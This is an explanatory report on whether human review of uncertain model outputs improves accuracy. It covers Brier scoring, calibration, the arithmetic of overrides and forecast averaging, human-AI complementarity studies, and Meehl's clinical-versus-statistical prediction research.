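# Can human analysts improve on the uncertain outputs of opaque models?

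## What it means to review a model's output, and how to tell whether review helps

Hospitals, banks, courts and intelligence agencies use statistical and machine-learning models to estimate things that nobody can yet observe, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Many of them ask a person to check the model's output before anyone acts on it, and in some fields the law requires this. Institutions add the check to make the final judgment more accurate, but it can also leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

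Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month, but the analyst who covers the region thinks the chance is 50%. Only one number can go into the briefing, so someone has to keep the 70%, replace it with 50%, or choose a number in between. Adjudicating a model's output means deciding in this way, case by case, whether to accept, change or reject it. An override is a reviewer's decision to replace the output with a different one.

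The model in this case is opaque because its user sees the 70% but cannot inspect, or cannot follow, how the model produced it. The vendor may keep the formula secret, or the model may be a neural network with millions of internal numbers that nobody can interpret, even when they are open to inspection. Either way, the analyst cannot examine the reasoning behind the estimate for weak points, as they could by questioning a colleague. They have only the number itself, their own knowledge of the region, and any record of the model's past performance.

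A model's record matters more than the uncertainty of its output. If the model has given 70% in several hundred earlier cases, and the event followed in about 70% of them, the analyst knows how far to trust its 70%, even though the ceasefire remains uncertain. Without such a record, the same figure might go with events that happen half the time or nine times in ten. For example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from 2024 in which language models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100% whether or not their answers were right, so a stated 90% was of little use in judging an answer.

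### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. To get the Brier score in its common modern form, code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Brier's own version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together and so ran from 0 to 2, which means that his figures need halving before anyone compares them with recent ones.)

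If the ceasefire holds, the model's 70% scores 0.09 and the analyst's 50% scores 0.25. If it collapses, the model's forecast scores 0.49 and the analyst's still scores 0.25. Whichever scores better at the end of the month, the result will be almost worthless as evidence about which of them to trust. Ten comparable cases provide slightly better evidence. If the event happens in seven of the ten, forecasting 70% each time averages 0.21 and forecasting 50% each time averages 0.25. If it happens in five, the 70% forecasts average 0.29, which is worse than 0.25. The two tie at six in ten, so changing 70% to 50% improves the average score only where events of this kind happen less than 60% of the time.

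The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% worsens it to 0.30. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a proper rule as one under which no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief.

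The Brier score is a single average, so two forecasters can get similar scores even though their forecasts have different strengths. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. These forecasts have perfect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, because it rained on 30% of the days that got a 30%. But they are useless for deciding which days to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster gives 55% on the wet days and 45% on the dry ones. These forecasts have perfect discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. Their calibration is poor, because it rained on all of the 55% days and none of the 45% days. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.20. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) warns against comparing models on the Brier score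 for this reason, unless one first splits it into its parts.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) split the score in this way for 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit had made over about six years. Using the overall frequency of events as the probability for every event would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered that by 0.182 and their miscalibration raised it by 0.016, for a final score of 0.074, which is very good. Most of the miscalibration came from underconfidence: the analysts were right more often than their probabilities implied. A simple formula that moved every forecast away from 50% cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes tuned the formula on these same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

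So a formula can repair calibration for models as well as for people. When Manokhin compared 21 prediction methods on 30 data sets, the popular method XGBoost was badly calibrated on nearly all of them. A standard correction lowered its average calibration statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, where anything above 1.96 counts as significant miscalibration, but its discrimination fell by 0.6%. A reviewer who lowers every 90% to 80% is doing what a few lines of code could do. A reviewer who can tell apart cases to which the model gave the same number contributes something harder.

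### Errors that lean and errors that scatter

Bias is the average error, and noise is the variation in error between judges or occasions. Suppose a type of event happens 60% of the time, and three analysts estimate its probability at 50%, 60% and 70%. Their average is right, so as a group they have noise but no bias. If they had said 70%, 80% and 90%, the noise would be the same, but they would also have a bias of 20 percentage points. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) sets out an equation from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. For the second set of estimates, that is 467 = 400 + 67, in squared percentage points.

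People tend to underestimate the noise in expert judgments. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters priced identical policies and the median difference between their prices was 55%. When 828 senior executives from various industries were asked how much expert judgments would vary, their median answer was 10%.

Scatter in forecasts can come from information as well as noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will give 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss will give 0% or 50%, and these forecasts vary because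 they contain information. A forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also give 0% or 50%. This variation is pure noise, but it looks the same to someone who sees only the forecasts.

The analyst may disagree with the model by 20 points because they are always pessimistic about ceasefires (bias), had a bad morning (noise), or have relevant information. Satopää and colleagues think it is arguably impossible to separate bias from noise in a forecast of a single event, and that doing so requires forecasts of many events.

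Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight-simulator research in which faulty advice led experienced pilots into dangerous decisions. Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting a machine's output although it is more accurate than the alternative. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) in which participants preferred erratic human judgments to steadier algorithmic predictions even when the predictions were more accurate. Both terms depend on the accuracy of the output as well as the analyst's response to it, so an analyst's decision to keep the 70% or write 50% instead does not by itself show either one.

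### Better than what?

A claim that review improves accuracy needs one of three baselines. Comparing the reviewed output with the person's unaided judgments tests whether the model helped. Comparing it with the model alone, as if the institution had accepted every output unchanged, tests whether the review improved accuracy. Comparing it with the more accurate of the two tests whether it was worth using both. Complementarity means that person and model together are more accurate than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this synergy, and calls a gain over the person alone "human augmentation".

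In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a model alone answers 800 correctly and a person alone answers 700 correctly. The person then reviews the model's answers and overrides 100 of them, correcting 45 wrong answers and making 55 right answers wrong. The reviewed output is therefore right in 800 + 45 − 55 = 790 cases.

| Baseline | Correct answers | Reviewed output (790 correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
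| Person alone | 700 | 90 better |
| Model alone | 800 | 10 worse |
| Better of the two (here the model) | 800 | 10 worse |

An institution that used to rely on unaided staff and now has them review a model's answers can truthfully report a large improvement, even though it would have done slightly better by using the model's answers unchanged.

Whether review improves accuracy depends entirely on the overrides. On a yes-or-no question, overriding helps if more than half of the overrides are right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. A person who is right 70% of the time can still get only 45% of overrides right, because overrides come from the cases where the person disagrees with a model that is usually correct.

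The ten lost cases are weak evidence that review did harm. The 900 outputs that the reviewer left alone don't affect the difference, and 100 tosses of a fair coin produce a split of 45 to 55, or a more uneven one, over a third of the time. The same proportions in 10,000 cases, with 450 corrections and 550 spoiled answers, would be hard to attribute to luck. The count also treats all errors as equally serious. If the 45 corrections caught missed cancers and the 55 spoiled answers led only to unnecessary follow-up scans, a hospital might gladly accept the trade.

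The better-of-the-two baseline matters most when the person is the stronger party. Suppose the starting figures were swapped, so that the model alone gets 700 and the person alone 800, and the reviewed output again gets 790. Review would look successful compared with the model alone, because it gets 90 more. But it gets 10 fewer than the person alone, so the institution would do better to have the person work without the model.

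The same patterns appear in real data. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used one set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone and so an example of complementarity. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one study, on videos of possible intestinal bleeding, clinicians alone were right 73% of the time, the simulated AI 83%, and the clinicians' final decisions 78%. The final decisions were less accurate than the AI because clinicians stood by their own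 reading against the AI's 1,059 times and were right in only 410 of those cases, or 39%. In another study, on colorectal lesions, clinicians were right in 79% of the cases where they stood by their own reading against the AI's, and their final accuracy of 80% was higher than both the 77% they reached alone and the AI's 73%.

Much published research cannot show whether human review improved on the model, because the experimenters never measured the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons between people using AI and people without it in *AutoAnalysis*, a continuously updated survey of experiments with generative AI. The people with AI did better by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and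 the AI alone. They caution that these 171 may be an unusual subset. Even so, whether an experiment supports human review depends on which baseline it used. Comparing against a person alone is appropriate where the alternative is to have no model, for instance because the law or professional ethics rules out automatic decisions, but it cannot justify adding a reviewer to a model that could run without one.

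### Reasons to expect help or harm, and the need for outcomes

A reviewer can help by using information that the model's data don't include. For example, an analyst may have heard this morning that one side's commander has been replaced, while the model's data end last week. Even without such information, a reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the model's, under conditions that can be derived from probability theory.

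The reasons to expect harm are just as ordinary. Reviewers add noise, some of it from fatigue or time pressure. They also adjust too little from the number in front of them, even when it is a poor guide, so a reviewer may spot a bad output and still correct only part of it. And people see patterns in random fluctuation, which gives them reasons for changes that the evidence does not support. The In-Mind article argues that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that approving one output after another feels wrong to them even where it would give the most accurate results.

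Nobody can tell from a single decision which of these effects is stronger. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that any measure of complementarity needs the true answers, and that if these were available at the time of decision, the model would be redundant. An institution can instead score past cases once the true answers are known, and use that track record as grounds for trusting the same procedure on the next case. The record can become unreliable when the vendor updates the model, the reviewers change their habits or the kinds of cases change.

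To test whether review helps, an institution has to store the model's original output, the final decision and the eventual outcome. To compare the final decision with what the person would have decided alone, it must also record the person's judgment before they see the model's output, because that judgment can't be recovered afterwards. Intelligence organisations seldom keep such records, according to Mandel and Barnes. Their analysts rarely state numeric probabilities, and the organisations do not routinely track outcomes. Even in the unusual unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, about a fifth of the numeric forecasts had no clear outcome, typically because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough for anyone to tell whether it had occurred.

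## When a second judgment can improve on a first

A person who is less accurate than a model can still improve its outputs, though even someone almost as accurate can make them worse. The result depends on which outputs the person changes and how often the person and the model make the same mistakes.

### Overriding a yes-or-no answer

On a yes-or-no question, every override either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Suppose a reviewer overrides a share v of all cases and is right in a fraction p of those overrides. They correct v × p of the cases and spoil v × (1 − p), so review changes accuracy by

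v × p − v × (1 − p) = v × (2p − 1)

This is above zero only if p is above one half. The formula doesn't include how accurate the reviewer would be across all cases. A reviewer who would get 55% right alone, but overrides 20 answers in 1,000 and is right on 15 of them, adds ten correct answers. The reviewer in the earlier example was right 70% of the time alone but on only 45 of 100 overrides, and so lost ten.

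The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as ordering a needless scan, changing "no tumour" to "tumour" is worthwhile whenever the reviewer is right in more than one in ten such overrides. The threshold also assumes that there are only two possible answers. With more than two, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, which does neither good nor harm. If 100 overrides corrected 40 wrong answers, spoiled 30 right ones and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 30, review would still be a net gain.

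Overriding a good model takes strong evidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it predicts that a ceasefire will hold. An analyst then learns that one side has replaced its commander, which happens in 30% of the ceasefires that go on to collapse and 10% of those that hold. Out of 100 ceasefires that the model predicts will hold, a new commander appears in 6 of the 20 that collapse and 8 of the 80 that hold. The analyst should therefore lower the probability from 80% to 57%, but still predict that the ceasefire will hold. To justify reversing the prediction, a new commander would have to be more than four times as common in ceasefires that collapse as in those that hold, rather than three times. If the model were right 95% of the time, a new commander would have to be more than 19 times as common.

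### Opportunity and replacement risk

How much a reviewer could improve on a model's outputs depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) define the "opportunity" as the share of cases in which the person is right and the model is wrong. They define the "risk" as the share in which the model is right and the person is wrong, so using the person's answer would replace a correct one.

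Someone who always knew which of the two answers to use would be wrong only when both answers are wrong. Such perfect selection would exceed the model's accuracy by the opportunity and the person's accuracy by the replacement risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is therefore the smaller of these amounts.

The table applies this to 1,000 questions. Working alone, the model gets 800 right and the person gets 700 right. Only the overlap between their errors changes from row to row.

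| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Opportunity | Replacement risk | Right under perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| As much as chance would produce | 60 | 140 | 240 | 940 |
| More than chance | 120 | 80 | 180 | 880 |
| Complete | 200 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

The replacement risk is 100 cases larger than the opportunity in every row, because the model gets 100 more questions right. The overlap between the person's errors and the model's determines the size of both. If the person also fails on every question that the model gets wrong, even perfect selection adds nothing, although the person is right 70% of the time. Accuracy scores alone therefore cannot show how much there is to gain. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a formula in which the opportunity is the person's accuracy times the model's error rate, minus the amount by which the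 joint error rate exceeds chance. In the third row that is 0.7 × 0.2 − (0.12 − 0.06) = 0.08, or 80 cases in 1,000. In their tests on AI oversight tasks, the opportunity was 12.7%.

Real reviewers do not choose perfectly which answers to override. In the third row, there are 80 answers they could correct and 180 they could spoil. A cautious reviewer who overrides half of the 80 and a tenth of the 180 corrects 40 answers and spoils 18. A bolder reviewer who overrides three quarters of the 80 and two fifths of the 180 corrects 60 and spoils 72, which leaves the institution worse off than if it had accepted every model answer. To break even here, a reviewer must be 2.25 times as likely to override when the model is wrong and the reviewer is right as when the model is right and the reviewer is wrong. Asking another person to break the tie does not change this, because the remaining overrides must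 still be right more than half the time to improve on the model.

### Averaging two numbers

When the output is a number, an analyst can also compromise between it and their own estimate. An analyst who estimates 50% and changes the model's 70% to 65% has given their own estimate a weight of one quarter. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the mathematics of such compromises in *Forecast combinations* to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts.

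Averaging two forecasts helps when their errors cancel. If the model's inflation forecast is 0.4 points too high and an economist's is 0.2 points too low, the midpoint is only 0.1 points too high, closer than either forecast. If both are too high, by 0.4 and 0.2 points, the midpoint is 0.3 points too high, and the economist's forecast alone would have been better. Whether averaging improves accuracy over many cases depends on how often the two forecasts err in opposite directions and how large each one's errors are.

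Machete (2011), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, gives a short derivation. Let w be the weight on the person and 1 − w the weight on the model. The error of the combined forecast is then w times the person's error plus 1 − w times the model's error. If neither party is biased, squaring this and averaging over many cases gives the variance of the combined error:

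w² × H² + (1 − w)² × M² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × H × M

Here H and M are the spreads (standard deviations) of the person's and the model's errors. The error correlation r is 1 if the two always err together in fixed proportion, 0 if their errors have no linear relation, and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions. The weight on the person that makes the variance smallest is

w = (M² − r × H × M) / (H² + M² − 2 × r × H × M)

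Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the person's 1.5. The variances are then 1 for the model and 2.25 for the person.

| Error correlation | Variance with equal weights | Best weight on the person | Variance with the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a judge this much weaker than the model, a plain average beats the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.25. At a correlation of 0.2, the plain average is slightly better than the model, and the best weighted average reduces the variance by 18%. At 0.5, the plain average has 19% more variance than the model alone, and the best weighted average reduces the variance by only 4%.

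The person's forecast should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below M/H, here 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Shifting the forecast slightly from the model's towards the person's removes a little of the model's error and adds a little of the person's. The part of the person's error that varies with the model's grows with both the correlation and the person's spread, and at a correlation of 0.67 it adds back exactly as much error as the shift removes. Above 0.67, the formula gives a negative weight, which means shifting the forecast away from the person's, but few institutions would know the correlation precisely enough to try this.

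Reviewers can also do harm by moving too far in the right direction. Any weight on the reviewer's judgment between zero and twice the best weight improves on the model alone, and any larger weight does worse. If these spreads described the ceasefire analyst and the model, and their errors correlated at 0.5, the best revision would lower the model's 70% to about 67%. Revising it below about 64% would be worse on average than keeping the 70%, even though the analyst's own estimate is 50%.

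A constant bias in the person's judgments adds (w × bias)² to the mean squared error, where w is the weight on the person. Suppose the analyst's estimates are too low by 1 on average, which equals the model's typical error. At a correlation of 0.2, this bias raises the mean squared error of equal weighting from 0.96 to 1.21, which is worse than the model alone. With a weight of 0.26 on the person, the error rises only from 0.82 to 0.88. It is best to measure the bias and subtract it before averaging. If that is impossible, the best weight falls to 0.19, but the correlation at which the person stops being useful remains 0.67.

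All of these results assume that the spreads and the correlation are known, but Wang and colleagues point out that institutions usually have to estimate them from past errors. Forecasters have repeatedly found that plain averages beat weights that should be better in theory, and the most common explanation is that short records give poor estimates. This supports equal weights when two forecasters are about equally good, because the best weights are then close to equal. The argument is weaker when one forecaster is clearly better. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the weight raises the variance by less than 0.03, while equal weighting raises it by 0.15.

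Wang and colleagues also warn that forecasts often have strongly correlated errors because they draw on overlapping information and similar methods. An analyst has the same problem if they read the news reports that went into the model's data, or if seeing the model's number first shifts their own estimate towards it.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely do with advice from an AI whose accuracy they do not know. This situation is common because models change often and people put them to new uses. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments and compare its predictions with their own, but they would have to run the experiments to learn how accurate the model's predictions are.

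In the basic model, the truth is a number, and the person and the AI each observe it with some error. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's outputs track them. The person does not know how closely the AI's outputs track the truth, and so considers a range of possibilities. They look for a way of using the AI that is at least as good as ignoring it under every possibility in that range, and better under at least one.

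The solution starts from the part of the AI's output that the person's own forecast does not predict. If the AI's output is usually 4 when the person forecasts 5, and this time it is 7, the unexpected part is +3. The person then raises their forecast by a small fraction of 3. A high output is hard to interpret because it can have two causes. The true value may be high, in which case the person's forecast is probably too low and should go up. Or the AI and the person may have made the same upward error, in which case the forecast is too high and should come down.

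Byun and Wilder prove that a small enough step towards the AI always helps if two conditions hold throughout the range. The AI's outputs must have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the person's. Positive correlation does not make improvement impossible, but it sets a limit:

largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance of AI and truth × share of error in the person's forecasts

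Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the last term is the fraction of the variance in the person's forecasts that comes from error. If that fraction is 40%, the shared error must stay below 40% of the AI's minimum covariance with the truth, and for a better forecaster with a fraction of 10%, the limit falls to 10%. So the more accurate the person is, the smaller the shared error must be for the AI's advice to be safe to use.

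None of this applies if the person knows the AI's quality. They then know how much to discount its output, so they can benefit whenever it contains information about the truth that their own forecast lacks, even if their errors and the AI's are positively correlated. They could learn the AI's quality from a record of its outputs and the eventual outcomes.

The same condition applies when the person must make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to fund an experiment that is worthwhile only if its effect is large enough. Under Byun and Wilder's rule, the AI's output changes the person's decision only if the change would be right at every level of AI quality the person considers possible. As the possible shared error approaches the limit, the rule changes fewer and fewer decisions.

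To see which situation people are in, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The human forecasts came from two sources:

- ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, supplied 7,383 forecasts on 181 questions. The errors of people and GPT-5 correlated at 0.96.
- A collection of 43 survey experiments in social science supplied predictions of how large each effect would be. The errors of people and GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.22.

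The error correlation of 0.96 overstates how similarly the two judged the questions. Each error is the difference between a forecast probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, and both forecasters share the same outcome. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time, both would be about 50 points too low when the event happened and about 50 points too high when it did not, so their errors would correlate at about 0.99. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A simple rescaling reduced the human forecasts' error to 0.154, so a formula could remove much of it.

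On ForecastBench, adding GPT-5's forecasts to the rescaled human ones left the error unchanged at 0.154. On the survey experiments, adding GPT-5-mini's forecasts lowered the error by about 3%, but with only 43 experiments this is weak evidence. Byun and Wilder also tried instructing the models to reason differently from people or to correct for likely human errors. Of 12 combinations of instruction and data set, only one made the correlation negative. In that one, GPT-5-mini was told to take a contrarian view of the survey experiments, and the combined error was about 6% lower than people's alone.

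The baseline throughout is the person alone, so "complementarity" means a gain over the person, and the combination could still be worse than the AI by itself. An institution that already has a model and is thinking of adding a reviewer needs to know whether the combination would beat the model alone. The algebra does not depend on which forecast comes from a person, so the result also holds with the roles reversed. If the institution knows its model's record but has never scored its reviewers, it can be sure of gaining from their adjustments only if their errors overlap little enough with the model's. The more accurate the model, the smaller that overlap must be.

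### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

When a person and a model both state how sure they are, it is not safe to follow whichever is surer, even if both are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider two or more perfectly calibrated judges who give probabilities on yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or a no without using any other information, and is scored by the share of questions it gets right.

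A rule counts as reliable here if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. This is a very low bar, but by the theorem a rule can meet it only by always following the same judge, except possibly where another judge is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge therefore have no such guarantee.

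A made-up set of 220 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80% | 33% | No |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 10 | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 20 | 33% | 80% | No |
| 80 | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 10 | 33% | 100% | Yes |

Both are calibrated. For example, the answer is yes in 80 of the 100 cases where the person says 80%. Each alone gets 190 of the 220 cases right. But in 40 cases, one gives a probability of 80% and the other 33%. The more confident judgment is then yes, and so is the average, at 57%, but the correct answer is no in all 40. Both rules therefore get only 180 cases right, fewer than either judge alone.

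Calibration describes all the cases to which a judge gives the same number, taken together. It guarantees nothing about the subset in which the other judge disagrees, which are the cases a reviewer has to decide. Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by building similar sets of cases for any rule that sometimes overrules each judge.

The theorem shows that calibration alone cannot guarantee that combining judgments will succeed. It does not show that combining them usually fails, because these cases are contrived and the same rules could do well on others. According to Peng and colleagues, a guarantee could come from data on how the two judges behave together. Anyone with a record of the cases above would notice that a split of 80% and 33% always ended in no, and could get all 220 right. A guarantee could also come from independence between the judges' errors. If three judges are each right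 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. But nobody can generally ensure that a person's errors are independent of a model's.

The exception for certainty suggests a cautious procedure in which the reviewer overrides the model only when its answer is obviously wrong. The guarantee holds only if the reviewer is never wrong when certain, and Peng and colleagues show that being 95% sure is not enough. Even without this guarantee, a reviewer who is occasionally wrong when certain can still help if more than half of the overrides are right.

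The result also depends on scoring judges by how many verdicts they get right. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average of two forecasters' probabilities never scores worse than the worse forecaster. In the 220 cases, each judge alone scores 0.103 and their average scores 0.076, even though the average gets fewer verdicts right. Averaging is therefore less risky for an institution that needs a probability than for one that needs a verdict, although the average may still score worse than the better forecaster alone.

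de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They assume that a decision maker knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and wants the best result in the worst case. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best strategy is to use the better source and ignore the other. With more actions, it is to split the decision into smaller comparisons and use the best source for each one. For a hospital, that might mean relying on the model to tell healthy scans from abnormal ones and on a radiologist to tell one abnormality from another, if each is better at that comparison.

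### Finding the right cases

The averaging formula uses one weight for every case, but reviewers know more in some cases than in others. Suppose that in routine cases the reviewer's errors have a spread of 1.5 and correlate with the model's at 0.67, so the reviewer should leave the model's number unchanged. In one case out of ten, the reviewer has fresh information, and their errors have a spread of only 0.5 and no correlation with the model's. The best weight on the reviewer's judgment in those cases is 0.8, which lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. If the reviewer mistakes a routine case for one of these and uses the same weight, the error rises from 1 to 1.8.

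With these numbers, the reviewer has better information than the model in a tenth of cases. Changing one of those forecasts reduces the error by as much as changing a routine one increases it, so review improves the forecasts only if more than half of the changes are to those cases. A reviewer who changed all of those forecasts and no others would lower the average error from 1 to 0.92. One who also changed an equal number of routine forecasts would leave the average at 1.

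An institution cannot tell from theory which of these reviewers it has. That depends on whether they can distinguish useful information from a mere feeling that a case is unusual, and this ability may differ between radiologists and loan officers.

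## Experts who adjust statistical predictions

Psychologists began comparing expert judgment with formulas in the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in hospitals and prisons. Companies have since built a much larger record of such comparisons, because their planners adjust computer-generated sales forecasts every week or month and soon find out how much the company sold.

### Clinicians against formulas

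In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release or a patient will respond to treatment. Meehl used the term clinical prediction for cases where a professional weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or a table of past frequencies determines the prediction, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

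Meehl's book and the research that followed it set rules for a fair comparison between clinicians and formulas. Both should have the same facts, so that the comparison tests how well each combines information rather than who collected more of it. These facts can include human impressions, such as an interviewer's rating of how withdrawn a patient seemed. The formula must predict new cases, because almost any formula does well on the cases used to build it. Whoever records the outcomes should not know the predictions. A 1941 comparison by the psychologist Phyllis Wittman, on patients receiving shock therapy, probably broke this last rule in a way that favoured the psychiatric staff, but her formula still beat them by a wide margin.

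By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 comparisons of formulas with clinicians, and in all but one the formula did at least as well. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, and Meehl had pointed out that a tie favours the formula because it costs less than a professional's time. Grove reviewed Meehl's work in *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) and concluded that his 1954 finding still held.

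Some psychologists objected to comparing experts' predictions with statistical ones at all. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl replied that a parole board has to decide many such cases, and it will make fewer mistakes overall if it uses the more accurate method.

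Other critics said that the tasks favoured formulas. Researchers tended to choose outcomes with hundreds of comparable past cases and facts that fit on a form. They often gave clinicians only the form, so the clinicians could not use what they would normally learn from meeting the patient, including things that nobody had thought to code. But Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews. The formulas' advantage also held across different tasks and types of judge, including experienced clinicians.

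This reply is weaker where there are few comparable cases. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls that field "algorithm-unfriendly" because much of the relevant information is hard to quantify and it is unclear which past events are comparable. A formula for predicting coups may therefore be poor, and an analyst may well beat it. But that is a reason to doubt the formula, and it does not justify a reviewer in adjusting a model that already has a good record.

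### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. A sociologist's equation uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion score to give a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that none of the 750 people in the sociologist's data had one, so the equation doesn't account for them.

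A broken leg is an easy case because it almost rules out a trip to the cinema. If the doctor had reported only that the professor looked tired at lunch, the trip would be slightly less likely, but the prediction should stand, as with the new commander in the ceasefire example.

Professionals who can overrule a formula seem to treat too many cases as exceptions. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from test results. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same results, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When they also saw the formula's conclusions, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, but both groups would have done better by copying the formula. Dawes, Faust and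 Meehl suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overruled formulas more sparingly, but they knew of no adequate test of this idea.

Most of these formulas were simple enough to work out by hand, so a clinician could see what went into them. With an opaque model, it is harder to adjust even for a real broken leg, because the clinician may not know whether the estimate already accounts for it. If the model has used the professor's medical records, a clinician who lowers the estimate counts the injury twice.

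### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

A company that makes food or medicine has to forecast sales of hundreds of products to decide how much to produce. Typically, software projects each product's past sales forward, and people from marketing, sales and production then meet and change some of the numbers. The software often uses exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past sales and gives the most weight to recent ones. Even so, the software is opaque to many of its users. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, notes that they usually have no training in the method and often do not understand where the numbers come from.

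Practitioners measure the benefit of an expert's adjustment by its forecast value added, which is the error of the forecast before the adjustment minus the error after it. Companies can routinely make this comparison with the model-alone baseline because they have both forecasts and the eventual sales on file. They can also measure each step of the process separately and drop the steps that add nothing.

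*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) provides the best-known evidence, based on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

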